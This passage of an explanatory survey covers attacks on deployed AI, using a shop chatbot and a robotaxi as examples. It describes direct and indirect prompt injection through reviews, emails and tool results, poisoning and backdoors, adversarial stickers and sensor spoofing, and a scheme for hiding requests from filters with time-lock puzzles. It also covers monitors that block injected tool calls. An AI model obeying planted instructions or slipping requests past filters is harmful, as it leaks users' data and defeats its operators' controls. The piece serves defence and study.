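# Attacks that interrupt, corrupt or bias deployed AI systems: chatbots and autonomous vehicles

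## What is attacked, and why deployed AI is a new target

An attack on a deployed AI system is a deliberate attempt to stop it from working, make it do the wrong thing or bias its answers, usually through its inputs. A deployed system is an AI model in real use, together with the software, data sources, tools or vehicle around it. Attackers often do not need to break in, because these systems must take in material from strangers to do their jobs. A web page, an email, a product review or a sticker on a road sign may be enough. A system's attack surface is the full set of points where an outsider can influence it.

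Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on AI systems, as opposed to criminals' use of AI as a tool, for instance to write phishing emails. The field has grown very large. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Two example systems, a shop's chatbot and a robotaxi, together have most of the weak points that matter.

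### One request through a chatbot

An online shop that sells kitchen goods might run a support chatbot. The chatbot uses a large language model, a program that has learned to process and produce text by training on vast amounts of it. The shop rents the model from an AI company. The shop's software gives the model standing instructions (the system prompt), help documents, notes on each customer's earlier conversations, and tools for looking up orders, paying refunds and sending email. These tools make the chatbot an agent, a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions.

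When a customer tells a shop's chatbot that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund, the model's input includes text from someone outside the shop, along with the photo and invoice the customer attaches. A hostile customer can type instructions meant to override the shop's own, which is called direct prompt injection.

The software now searches the help documents, a step known as retrieval. It converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored passages whose numbers are closest, and adds those passages to the model's input. If the stored documents contain only the shop's returns policy, outsiders can do little to influence them. But a shop may well add suppliers' manuals and product reviews, and anybody can write a review. Text that an attacker plants in a review can reach the model weeks later, when a customer asks about the same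 kettle. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction in material the model reads and never has to talk to the chatbot. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.

Next, the software adds its saved notes on this customer. The model wrote these after earlier conversations, so an instruction that got into them last month can reappear today. Then the model calls the order database. The record comes back as text that includes a delivery note from the courier and a gift message from whoever placed the order, both written by outsiders. The model reads this result, chooses the next tool, and repeats the process until the refund and a confirmation email have gone out. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of the attack surface of agents, Dehghantanha (2026) recommends treating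 the model in this loop as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must check before anything runs. The same caution applies to the final answer, which may go straight into a web page or another program.

Some openings for attack exist long before the conversation starts. The AI company trained the model on text from across the web, and the shop may have installed a plugin from a firm it knows little about. Poisoning means planting material in training data, a document store or a memory to change the system's later behaviour. If the change appears only when a chosen trigger is present, it is called a backdoor.

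These footholds last for very different lengths of time. In Dehghantanha's classification, an injected prompt lasts for a session, a poisoned document stays as long as the index keeps it, and a compromised plugin can come back through the update channel. For the shop, a hostile review can do more harm than a hostile chat message, because it can spoil the conversations of thousands of other people, while the message mostly spoils the attacker's own.

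### One stretch of road through a robotaxi

A robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, takes in light and radio signals, whereas the chatbot takes in words. Suppose a robotaxi is carrying a passenger past roadworks and a parked van towards a junction with a stop sign.

An autonomous vehicle's cameras record signs, lane markings, other vehicles and pedestrians, and a neural network labels each of them. An outsider can paint, cover or project an image onto anything the cameras can see. When NIST announced the January 2024 edition of its taxonomy, it gave two examples: markings on a stop sign that make a vehicle mistake it for a speed limit sign, and confusing lane markings that make a vehicle veer off the road. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misreads it.

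LiDAR measures the distance to objects around the car by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. A person at the roadside with a suitable laser can send back false echoes. A radio transmitter can imitate the signals of the satellites the car uses to work out its position. Both attacks are forms of sensor spoofing, which means feeding a false signal to a camera, LiDAR or positioning receiver.

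The car compares what it senses with a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and signs. Outsiders cannot normally edit this map, but if the operator updates it from what its cars observe, enough misplaced traffic cones might in principle be added to it. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, using a list of nearby objects and a prediction of where each will go. Anybody can influence the planner directly, without any technology, by stepping in front of the car. If the planner finds no safe way past the roadworks, the car stops and requests remote support. Staff in a control room look at the camera pictures over a mobile network and suggest a route. An attacker who jams the network, or causes many cars to request help at once, can keep the passenger waiting.

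Unlike many chatbots, the robotaxi has sources of information that partly check one another. If stickers hide the stop sign from the cameras, the map may still contain it, so a misreading in one component does not by itself determine what the car does. The chatbot can have a similar check, such as payment software that rejects the model's command to refund £5,000. An attack achieves system-level success when it changes what the whole product does, and many striking results in this field fall short of that.

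### Interruption, corruption and bias

Attacks on either system have one of three aims.

| Aim | Result of the attack | Chatbot | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The system stops, slows down or refuses legitimate work | A planted line in a manual leads the model to treat the order search as forbidden, and it turns honest customers away | False laser echoes look like an obstacle across the lane, and the car stops |
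| Corruption | The system produces wrong output or takes an action its user did not want | A planted line in a review leads the model to email a customer's address to a stranger | Stickers make a stop sign register as a speed limit sign, and the car drives on |
| Bias | The output still looks normal but leans towards what the attacker wants | The chatbot keeps recommending one maker's kettles | False traffic reports send cars along a road past a particular business |

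Bias in this sense is something an attacker causes. In discussions of AI, the word also commonly refers to unfairness that a model picks up from its data without anyone intending it. The robotaxi example is a bit strained, because people soon notice a car that drives oddly. Biasing attacks mostly concern systems that advise people.

Data theft has no row in the table because it is usually a result of corruption. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that make a model forward a user's emails to an attacker's inbox, or send a user's uploaded files to an address the attacker controls. In each case, the data leaks because the system does something its user did not want. Some data theft does not change the system's behaviour. For example, an attacker can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data by asking a model ordinary questions and studying the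 answers.

NIST's taxonomy divides these attacks differently. Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI, which labels or forecasts (the robotaxi's camera software), from generative AI, which produces text or images (the chatbot). For both, they distinguish attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. For generative AI they add misuse, meaning attacks that get round the owner's restrictions on a system's output. Interruption corresponds to availability. Corruption and bias both come under integrity, where Vassilev and colleagues mention disruption in "subtle ways that may not be obvious to the end user". It is still useful to separate corruption from bias because finding them takes different methods. A wrongly paid refund appears in the accounts, while a chatbot's bias towards one brand shows only across many answers.

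NIST's categories have changed before and may change again. In January 2024 NIST listed evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse attacks, a list that mixes methods with goals. NIST presented the March 2025 edition as the finalized guidelines, with a restructured section on generative AI. The earlier edition used "abuse" to mean planting false information in a web page or document for an AI to absorb, which now falls largely under indirect prompt injection. In early December 2026 NIST's publication page for Vassilev and colleagues still showed the March 2025 edition, with a note about one erroneous page, and listed no successor.

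### Why deployment creates a target

The idea that deploying AI exposes its owner to new attacks predates chatbots that can use tools. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is mainly about attackers who use AI, but it also points out that anyone who adopts a novel AI system takes on its unsolved weaknesses. It gives the example of self-driving cars and an altered stop sign. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) is a full-length policy paper on this point. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) applies it to assistants, which it calls "a new target for abuse" by people who exploit the systems themselves. These works make four main claims, some stronger than others.

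Attackers can use ordinary objects and text to attack a deployed AI system. Comiter writes that physical objects can now be used for a cyberattack, so an attacker may need some tape but no computer. For text, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* similarly observes that attackers can exploit an application remotely by planting prompts in data it is likely to retrieve. This is probably the most important of the four claims, though it is easy to overstate how new it is. Comiter compares these attacks to the inflatable tanks the Allies used to mislead German reconnaissance before D-Day, which shows that people have long fooled pattern recognition with painted objects. The difference today is that many more decisions follow directly from the recognition, without a person checking the image.

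One model also serves many users, so one flaw can appear in many places. Brundage and colleagues warned that if identical AI systems control many robots, a single attack could make all of them fail at once. Comiter borrowed the farming term "monoculture" for an industry in which every firm relies on the same model. Generative AI has moved a long way toward monoculture because, as Vassilev and colleagues describe, many applications are built on a small number of general-purpose models and can inherit their weaknesses. An injection that works on the kettle shop's chatbot may well work on other shops' chatbots that rent the same model. Comiter reported in 2019 that carmakers mostly built their own systems. Within one operator's fleet, though, a sticker that fools one car will likely fool the next. Comiter grants that sharing a model can also improve protection, because a specialist supplier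 can spend more on it than each customer could alone.

Attacks on a chatbot can do more harm when it has more permissions. A stranger cannot open the shop's order database directly, but can gain access by steering a chatbot that can. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* judged that attacks on assistants still had somewhat limited impact in 2024, because assistants were mostly text-based chatbots. It expected the impact to grow as they gained plugins, internet access and possibly control of operating systems. That forecast has held up. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes systems that plan and take actions in the real world, sometimes "with little to no human oversight".

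The last claim is that nobody can patch learned behaviour like a line of code. A programmer can fix an ordinary bug by rewriting the lines that contain it, but a model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers, none of which is wrong by itself. Comiter notes that ordinary security flaws are usually unknown but easy to fix once found, whereas everyone knows about this one and nobody has a fix.

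Developers retrain models and filter inputs, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* acknowledges that they often patch particular attacks. However, they cannot show that no similar attack remains. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, so most defences are trusted because they have appeared to work so far.

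### How much of this is ordinary software security

Arguably, little of this is new. NIST's taxonomy and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* both compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text entered in a web form runs as a database command. Many vulnerabilities in agents are ordinary programming errors. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws in 11 software frameworks through which an attacker could run code remotely. Even Comiter, who argues strongly that attacks on AI are new and writes that "90-letter passwords won't save the day", concedes that many attackers first need a stolen dataset or details of the model, and that conventional defences make these harder to obtain.

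In its January 2026 request, issued through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST explicitly set aside risks that AI agents share with other software, such as faults in authentication or memory management. The risks it counted as new were attacks through hostile data during training or use, models with deliberate backdoors, and models that cause harm without any attacker because they pursue the wrong objective. Some of the defences it mentioned come from ordinary security, such as least privilege (each program gets only the permissions it needs) and zero trust (no component is trusted merely because it is inside the network). It also mentioned teaching a model to rank instructions by their source, which does not come from ordinary security.

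The replies supported this division. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring novel threats, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the request had asked commenters to name threats unique to agents. *Agent Security RFI*, a reply from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, gives a reason for treating the threats as new. It argues that traditional software executes instructions set in advance, while agents interpret inputs and select their own actions, so an organisation has to trust their judgement as well as their execution.

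Many of the threats to the shop and the taxi operator are ordinary security problems, such as a stolen staff password, a refund tool that accepts any amount, or a jammed link to the control room. A false satellite signal is mostly an ordinary problem too, since it can fool a receiver that contains no learned component. The review that changes a refund decision and the sticker that changes a label are different because they exploit what a model has learned, which a conventional patch cannot correct. Conventional security can still limit the damage, for example with a cap on refunds that applies whatever the model outputs.

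### What attackers know and how often they succeed

How much the attacker knows affects which attacks are possible and how to interpret a test. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between these two. For example, the attacker may know the model's design but not its learned numbers.

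Researchers use white-box tests mainly to probe the worst case, but the tests can also be realistic. If the shop's chatbot runs on a model that anyone can download, an attacker can practise on their own copy. Black-box attacks need the least access, but they are much easier to try on the chatbot than on the robotaxi. A person on the shop's website can send hundreds of messages with little effort, whereas somebody with a sticker has to wait for a robotaxi to come past. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack with it in mind.

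The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated test procedure. A low rate can mislead when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 63 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are seldom independent. A text that fails against a model once will often fail again.

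The test procedure matters as much as the reported success rate. One test may count an attack as successful when the model produces a refund command, while another may count it only when money leaves the account. Tests may also allow different numbers of attempts, such as one or fifty. Vassilev and colleagues call results in this field "routinely incomparable" because papers start from different assumptions and methods, which is a good reason not to compare percentages from different studies directly.

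### Where the evidence comes from

Mathematical theory can prove that certain attacks must exist, or that no filter of a given kind will catch them all, but it can't show how often people will try them. Experiments and public contests measure whether an attack works under conditions the organisers choose, often on a single component. Tests on finished products, such as cars on sale to the public, include the checks around the model, but they cover few products, and a software update can invalidate the results.

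Web scans search real pages for planted instructions. They can show that people are attempting attacks, but not whether any model followed the instructions. In audits, researchers ask chatbots ordinary questions and check the answers for planted claims. An audit can detect a biased answer even when it can't prove who caused it.

Incident reports come closest to recording actual harm, but they are too patchy for anyone to calculate a rate of attack. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public collections. The largest it describes, the AI Incident Database, held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, but it covers harms of every kind, including accidents and wrongful arrests that involved no attack. Contributors are inconsistent in filling in the optional fields, which include attacker intent. The more specialised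 AI Vulnerability Database showed 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports.

Trials of defences are most directly relevant to the shop or the taxi operator, provided that the attackers in the trial know the defence and adapt to it. Vassilev and colleagues observe that such testing is difficult and slow, so researchers often test less rigorously. They add that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries an attack the designers had not foreseen.

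## Theory: why inputs can take control of a model

### How instructions and documents become one sequence

The kitchen shop's chatbot gets standing instructions from the shop, a question from a customer and a product review from a stranger. Before the model runs, the shop's software joins these texts end to end, with markers where each one starts and ends. A tokeniser then cuts the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses a table to convert each number into a vector, a list of up to several thousand values, and from then on computes only with vectors.

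The embedding table has one vector per token, so "refund" gets the same vector whether the shop's owner or a stranger typed it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compares public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the tokeniser, 62 to 82 per cent of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the messages.

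The model then mixes the vectors through a mechanism called attention. At each position in the sequence, attention adds up information from other positions, each with a weight that depends on the text. Suppose the model has reached position *c*, where it will either answer the customer or call the refund tool. Pant and colleagues split the sum at such a position into two parts:

*h*(*c*) = Σ over trusted *j* of *α*(*c*, *j*) *v*(*j*) + Σ over untrusted *j* of *α*(*c*, *j*) *v*(*j*)

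Here *v*(*j*) is the information from position *j*, and *α*(*c*, *j*) is its weight. The weights on untrusted positions can't all be zero, or the chatbot couldn't use the customer's question. But the formula doesn't limit which decisions the untrusted part may influence, so the same sum can carry a reviewer's remark about a cracked lid or a planted command.

Finally, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A refund command is a series of these tokens that the shop's software treats as a tool call. No step checks whether the text that led to the command came from somebody authorised to order a refund.

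Developers train models to rank text by its markers, with system instructions above the user's message and fetched documents at the bottom. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the markers affect a model's internal processing. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five kinds of marker and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the marker from the model's internal values. Because only the markers differed, the probe could learn only their effect. They then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening in which a model had written out its reasoning before answering.

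With the correct markers, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average 85 per cent probability of being the model's own reasoning. Without markers, the average was 83 per cent. When the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's text, it was 85 per cent again, and the probability of user text was only 2 per cent, so the writing style outweighed the label. Ye and colleagues found much the same for text that reads like a user's request but is labelled as a fetched document, which is the usual situation in indirect prompt injection. A probe alone can't show that this confusion causes attacks to succeed, but when the researchers rewrote attack texts to remove the imitated style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell sharply. The shop's software can strip imitation markers out of a review, but it has no comparable way to remove a writing style.

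### Why databases can separate commands from data

Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, and programmers found a fix. The attack works when a website pastes a customer's text, such as an order number, into a command in SQL, the standard database language. The fix is a parameterised query, a command with an empty slot for the customer's text. The database works out the command's structure separately from that text, so it treats whatever goes into the slot only as a value to search for.

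David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent of that slot. Inside a model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark passages as data or try to detect attacks, but these methods all add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. David C considers the common comparison with SQL injection dangerous because experienced web developers may expect a fix for prompt injection as complete as the one for SQL injection.

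David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but if they can't repair the model, they should assume that some attacks will succeed and ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A chatbot reading a stranger's review would then have no more power over refunds than the stranger has.

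Security writer Bruce Schneier compares language models to old telephone networks in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Those networks carried control tones on the same line as voices, so callers who produced the right tone could make free calls. Phone companies stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Schneier argues that nobody can do the same for a language model, because its usefulness depends on data changing what it does.

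Whether models can reliably separate instructions from data remains an open question. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points to computer memory, where a region can be writable or executable but not both, and poses a similar division for models as a research problem, "if attainable". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) predicts that such a division would stop many injections but probably not all. For example, a user may reasonably ask an agent to follow the steps in a manual. The system must then identify the instructions in the manual and decide which to follow, which is much of the original problem.

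### A formal definition of prompt injection

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) defines a prompt injection attack as one that modifies the data of a target task so that the application accomplishes an injected task instead. For the shop, the target task might be to summarise reviews of a kettle, and the injected task to email a customer's address to a stranger. The word "instead" makes this definition rather narrow, because a chatbot that summarises the reviews but favours one brand has arguably still accomplished its target task.

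A broader version appears in *PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of injection attacks. It describes the model's input as *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's message and *d* is a set of data segments such as retrieved documents, tool results and stored memories. The attacker writes a text *x* of *k* tokens and inserts it into *u* for a direct injection or into *d* for an indirect one. The model produces a response *R*. A fixed judge then decides whether *R* meets the attacker's objective *O* in violation of the system's rules. The attacker looks for the text that comes closest to

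sup over *x* of Pr[JUDGE(*R*, *O*) = true]

The abbreviation "sup" stands for supremum, here the highest success probability that any text of that length can reach. The definition uses a probability because models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same text may work once and fail the next time. The objective can be a leaked address, a refused refund or a slanted recommendation, so the definition covers corruption, interruption and bias. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety because testers try a limited number of texts, and their best result is only a lower bound on the maximum.

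The hard part is the judge's decision about whether an input is an attack. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. Whether it is an attack depends on whether the approval is real, which nobody can determine from the wording.

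### How small changes fool an image classifier

An attack on the robotaxi's camera software has a similar mathematical form. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) be the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is for an image *x* with correct label *y*. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

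maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*

The limit *ε* keeps the alteration *δ* hard to see. An attacker using a sticker has a different limit: they can use any colours, but only in a small area. They still search for the most damaging input within that limit.

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results: score = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*. Suppose a positive score means "stop sign". To lower it, the attacker reduces every pixel value that has a positive weight by *ε* and raises every pixel value that has a negative weight by *ε*. All the changes now push the score in the same direction, and it falls by *ε* Σ|*w*ᵢ|. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and each value moves by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale, the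 fall is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the score is the logarithm of the odds, a fall from 3.0 to −2.9 cuts the model's probability of a stop sign from 95 per cent to about 5 per cent. Random changes of the same size barely affect the score, because they mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.01 in size, they typically shift the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. A developer who tests the model on pictures with random noise could therefore miss the weakness.

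Deep networks have nonlinear steps between their layers, such as a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. As the image changes, some units switch on or off, which changes how much each pixel matters. The linear calculation can therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of changing the image. Attackers handle this by altering the image in small steps. At each step, they compute the gradient, which measures how each pixel value affects the loss at the current image, and move the image along it. If a step takes the image beyond the limit, they bring it back within the limit.

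Text needs a different search because a word can't be changed by 1/255, as a pixel value can. Attackers can swap tokens and keep the swaps that raise the probability of the response they want. This search is more awkward, but attackers have more freedom because a passage hidden in a web page doesn't have to resemble anything in particular.

### Limits on robust classifiers

Some theorems limit what any classifier can achieve. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier results, including one by Tsipras and colleagues on the conflict between robustness and accuracy. In a simplified example of how this conflict arises, one strong feature of a sign indicates the correct label 95 per cent of the time, and 150,528 independent weak features each lean towards the correct label by only 0.0077 standard deviations.

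A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by twice its lean reverses all the leans, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists such tiny shifts but is right only 95 per cent of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for data of this kind, any classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy is right in at most 19 per cent of cases under attack.

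The proof depends on artificial data, and real road signs may offer more features that are both strong and hard to alter. A robotaxi also has a map and other sensors, which the theorem leaves out.

Guarantees exist within narrow limits. Bhatt and colleagues also list randomised smoothing, a method studied by Cohen and colleagues. A classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. One can then prove that no alteration below a certain length changes the result, with length measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 99 per cent of the copies in agreement, the guaranteed length is about 1.16. Changing all 150,528 values in an image by just 1/255 gives a length of 1.52, which is outside the guarantee.

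### Limits on filters

A wrapper is a program that rewrites a prompt before the model receives it. The main theorem of Bhatt and colleagues is that no wrapper can simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and ensure that every output is safe. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected, with no gaps, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

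For example, suppose each prompt is a point on a line from 0 to 1, where its position is its harm score and only prompts below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper must leave every safe prompt unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Since similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof with the Lean proof checker, so the main question is how much it covers. The basic theorem guarantees a failure only at the threshold, where the output may be harmless. A larger unsafe region follows only if harm rises steeply enough beyond the threshold. In the data they used, GPT-5-Mini never exceeded the chosen threshold, so the theorem didn't apply to it. Developers can also avoid the theorem's assumptions by refusing a prompt, filtering the output or retraining the model. Under the corresponding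 theorem for a finite set of prompts, a wrapper that makes everything safe must rewrite some different prompts identically. This is hardly a defect, since a wrapper that replaces every suspicious message with the same harmless sentence does so by design.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve. In their example, the solver must compute *r*^(2^*t*) modulo *n*, which takes about *t* successive squarings, but the puzzle's maker knows the prime factors of *n* and can take a shortcut.

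The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key, and hides the result in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, recover the request and carry it out, but the filter does not, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in this proof may behave in a contrived way, since they design it to look for hidden puzzles, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They also constructed a model and a standard of harm for which output filters fail, even filters that run for longer than the model. Both results show that bad cases exist, so they are of little use for predicting how a filter would perform on an ordinary commercial chatbot. A developer could use a filter as powerful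 as the model, or one that inspects the model's internals. A cap on refunds would still work, because it doesn't depend on finding the hidden request.

### Limits on separating instructions from data

Pant and colleagues aimed their theorem directly at the shared sequence. They assume that trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal computation, that nothing in the architecture permanently enforces the source of each part, and that the resulting values decide whether the model refuses, calls a tool or writes to memory. They also assume that the internal vectors for trusted and untrusted text overlap. If someone sees a vector that is equally likely to come from either source, the lowest possible error rate in guessing which is

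½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

The proof then relies on the many ways to write the same thing. An attacker can paraphrase a sentence, translate it or use unusual characters, but developers can train on only finitely many versions. Pant and colleagues conclude that training can't guarantee the same decision for every version, and that perfect prevention inside such a model is impossible.

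The conclusion is worded more strongly than the proof supports. Good behaviour on a finite set of examples never guarantees good behaviour on all the others, but that doesn't mean every trained model must fail on one of them. The property in the theorem is also an odd stand-in for security. It requires decisions to depend on the meaning of untrusted text rather than its encoding, so a model that obeyed every planted command, however it was worded, would satisfy it. The theorem does show that developers who want a guarantee need something besides more training. Pant and colleagues suggest hard restrictions on attention, source tags that outsiders can't alter, or a separate program that authorises tool calls.

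Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved a simpler and more general result. Suppose an agent receives exactly the same information whether a manager has approved a refund or an attacker has invented the approval. The agent must pay with the same probability *p* in both cases, so it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50 per cent or more.

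The theorem holds for any way of making the decision, including a human clerk with the same information. It requires that two such situations exist, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove for every product. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents gain autonomy. If the shop's software can look up the approval in a record that outsiders can't change, the information differs between the two situations and the theorem no longer applies to them.

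### Does an imperfect model make the whole system insecure?

Schneier (2025) wrote in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* that "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." It is reasonable to doubt that anyone can fix this in the language model itself, because no known training method or filter comes with a general guarantee. The case for the same pessimism about whole systems is much weaker, because most of these theorems don't cover software that restricts what the model can do.

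*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a positive result about such software. In one of its examples, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. An attacker has planted an instruction in the email to fetch a web address containing the account number, which would send the number to the attacker. Dongol adds a monitor, a separate program that must approve every tool call, and has it withdraw web access as soon as the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor blocks it.

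To define security, Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. Dongol proved that the agent is secure in this sense if, when it first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. A denied call changes nothing the attacker can see, so the reference agent can match it by waiting. The theorem, which Dongol verified with the proof assistant Isabelle, holds even if the model resists no injections.

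It does need a carefully built system, in which a trusted component fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted and every tool call passes through the monitor. Each injection must trigger no more than one call, at a moment that doesn't depend on the secrets. The attacker must not see refusals or the timing of the agent's steps. Order also matters, because if the agent reads the email first and gives up its sending tool a step later, an injected call can run in between.

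Requiring Alice's approval instead of withdrawing the email tool can also fail, because if she approves one use of the tool, an injection may use that approval to send private data. Requiring her to approve the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the replies may still learn whether the private data matches what she approved.

The protection can make an agent much less useful. An agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to that message. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure by his definition, so developers have to test separately whether the agent still does its job. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian similarly object that if a design isolates untrusted text, the agent can't act on a genuine approval in an email.

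Dongol's theorem does not cover the shop's chatbot as described so far, because the model chooses each tool as it goes along. With a fixed plan and a monitor, the shop could rule out many leaks of customer data. It would still have no protection against a review that makes the chatbot favour one kettle, because a slanted answer requires no forbidden call. A planted line that makes the chatbot turn customers away also leaks no data, and Dongol excludes such hijacking from his work.

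This kind of solution is harder to apply to the robotaxi. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument also applies to sensors. If a false laser echo produces exactly the same data as a real pedestrian, a car that brakes for one will brake for the other. A camera can tell them apart unless the attacker fools it too. When the evidence remains unclear, payment software can hold a refund for a day with little harm. A moving car has no equally harmless option, because stopping suddenly can cause a collision and may be what the attacker wanted.

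## Experiments and contests with hidden instructions

The theorems show that planted text can take control of a model under certain assumptions. Researchers measure how often this happens by building agents and hiding instructions in the material the agents read. Many of these tests use email, because anyone who knows an address can send text to the assistant that reads the mailbox.

### From a planted email to a harmful action

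*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email concerns a critical deadline. Another, written by an attacker to look like marketing, tells the assistant to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a harmless-looking summary of the other emails and may miss the deadline.

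*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents and divides an attack into six stages. In the email example, the attacker first sends the message, which requires no access to the assistant. The assistant must then fetch it. Next, the model reads the planted sentence and may treat it as an instruction. If so, it writes a tool call, which the software around the model carries out with the user's permissions. The effect can outlast the conversation if the assistant saves the instruction in its memory or passes it to another agent. The last stage is detection and recovery, which may never happen if the user sees only the summary.

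*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a Microsoft contest in which participants wrote emails to make an AI assistant send a particular message to a particular address. An attacker's email can only work if the assistant retrieves it, so the contest varied how many emails the assistant retrieved, how the software ranked them and where the attacker's email was in the mailbox. Participants could not see the assistant's answers, and the organisers kept the exact name of the tool that sent the message secret.

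Some participants succeeded anyway. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) concluded that attackers do not always need to see a model's output. One grand prize winner pointed out that a real attacker would test on their own account first, so the contest was in this respect harder than a real attack.

*Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, which could read web pages, and on test applications built with GPT-4. Earlier work had mostly considered users who typed hostile text to the model themselves.

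### Scoring the user's task and the attacker's task

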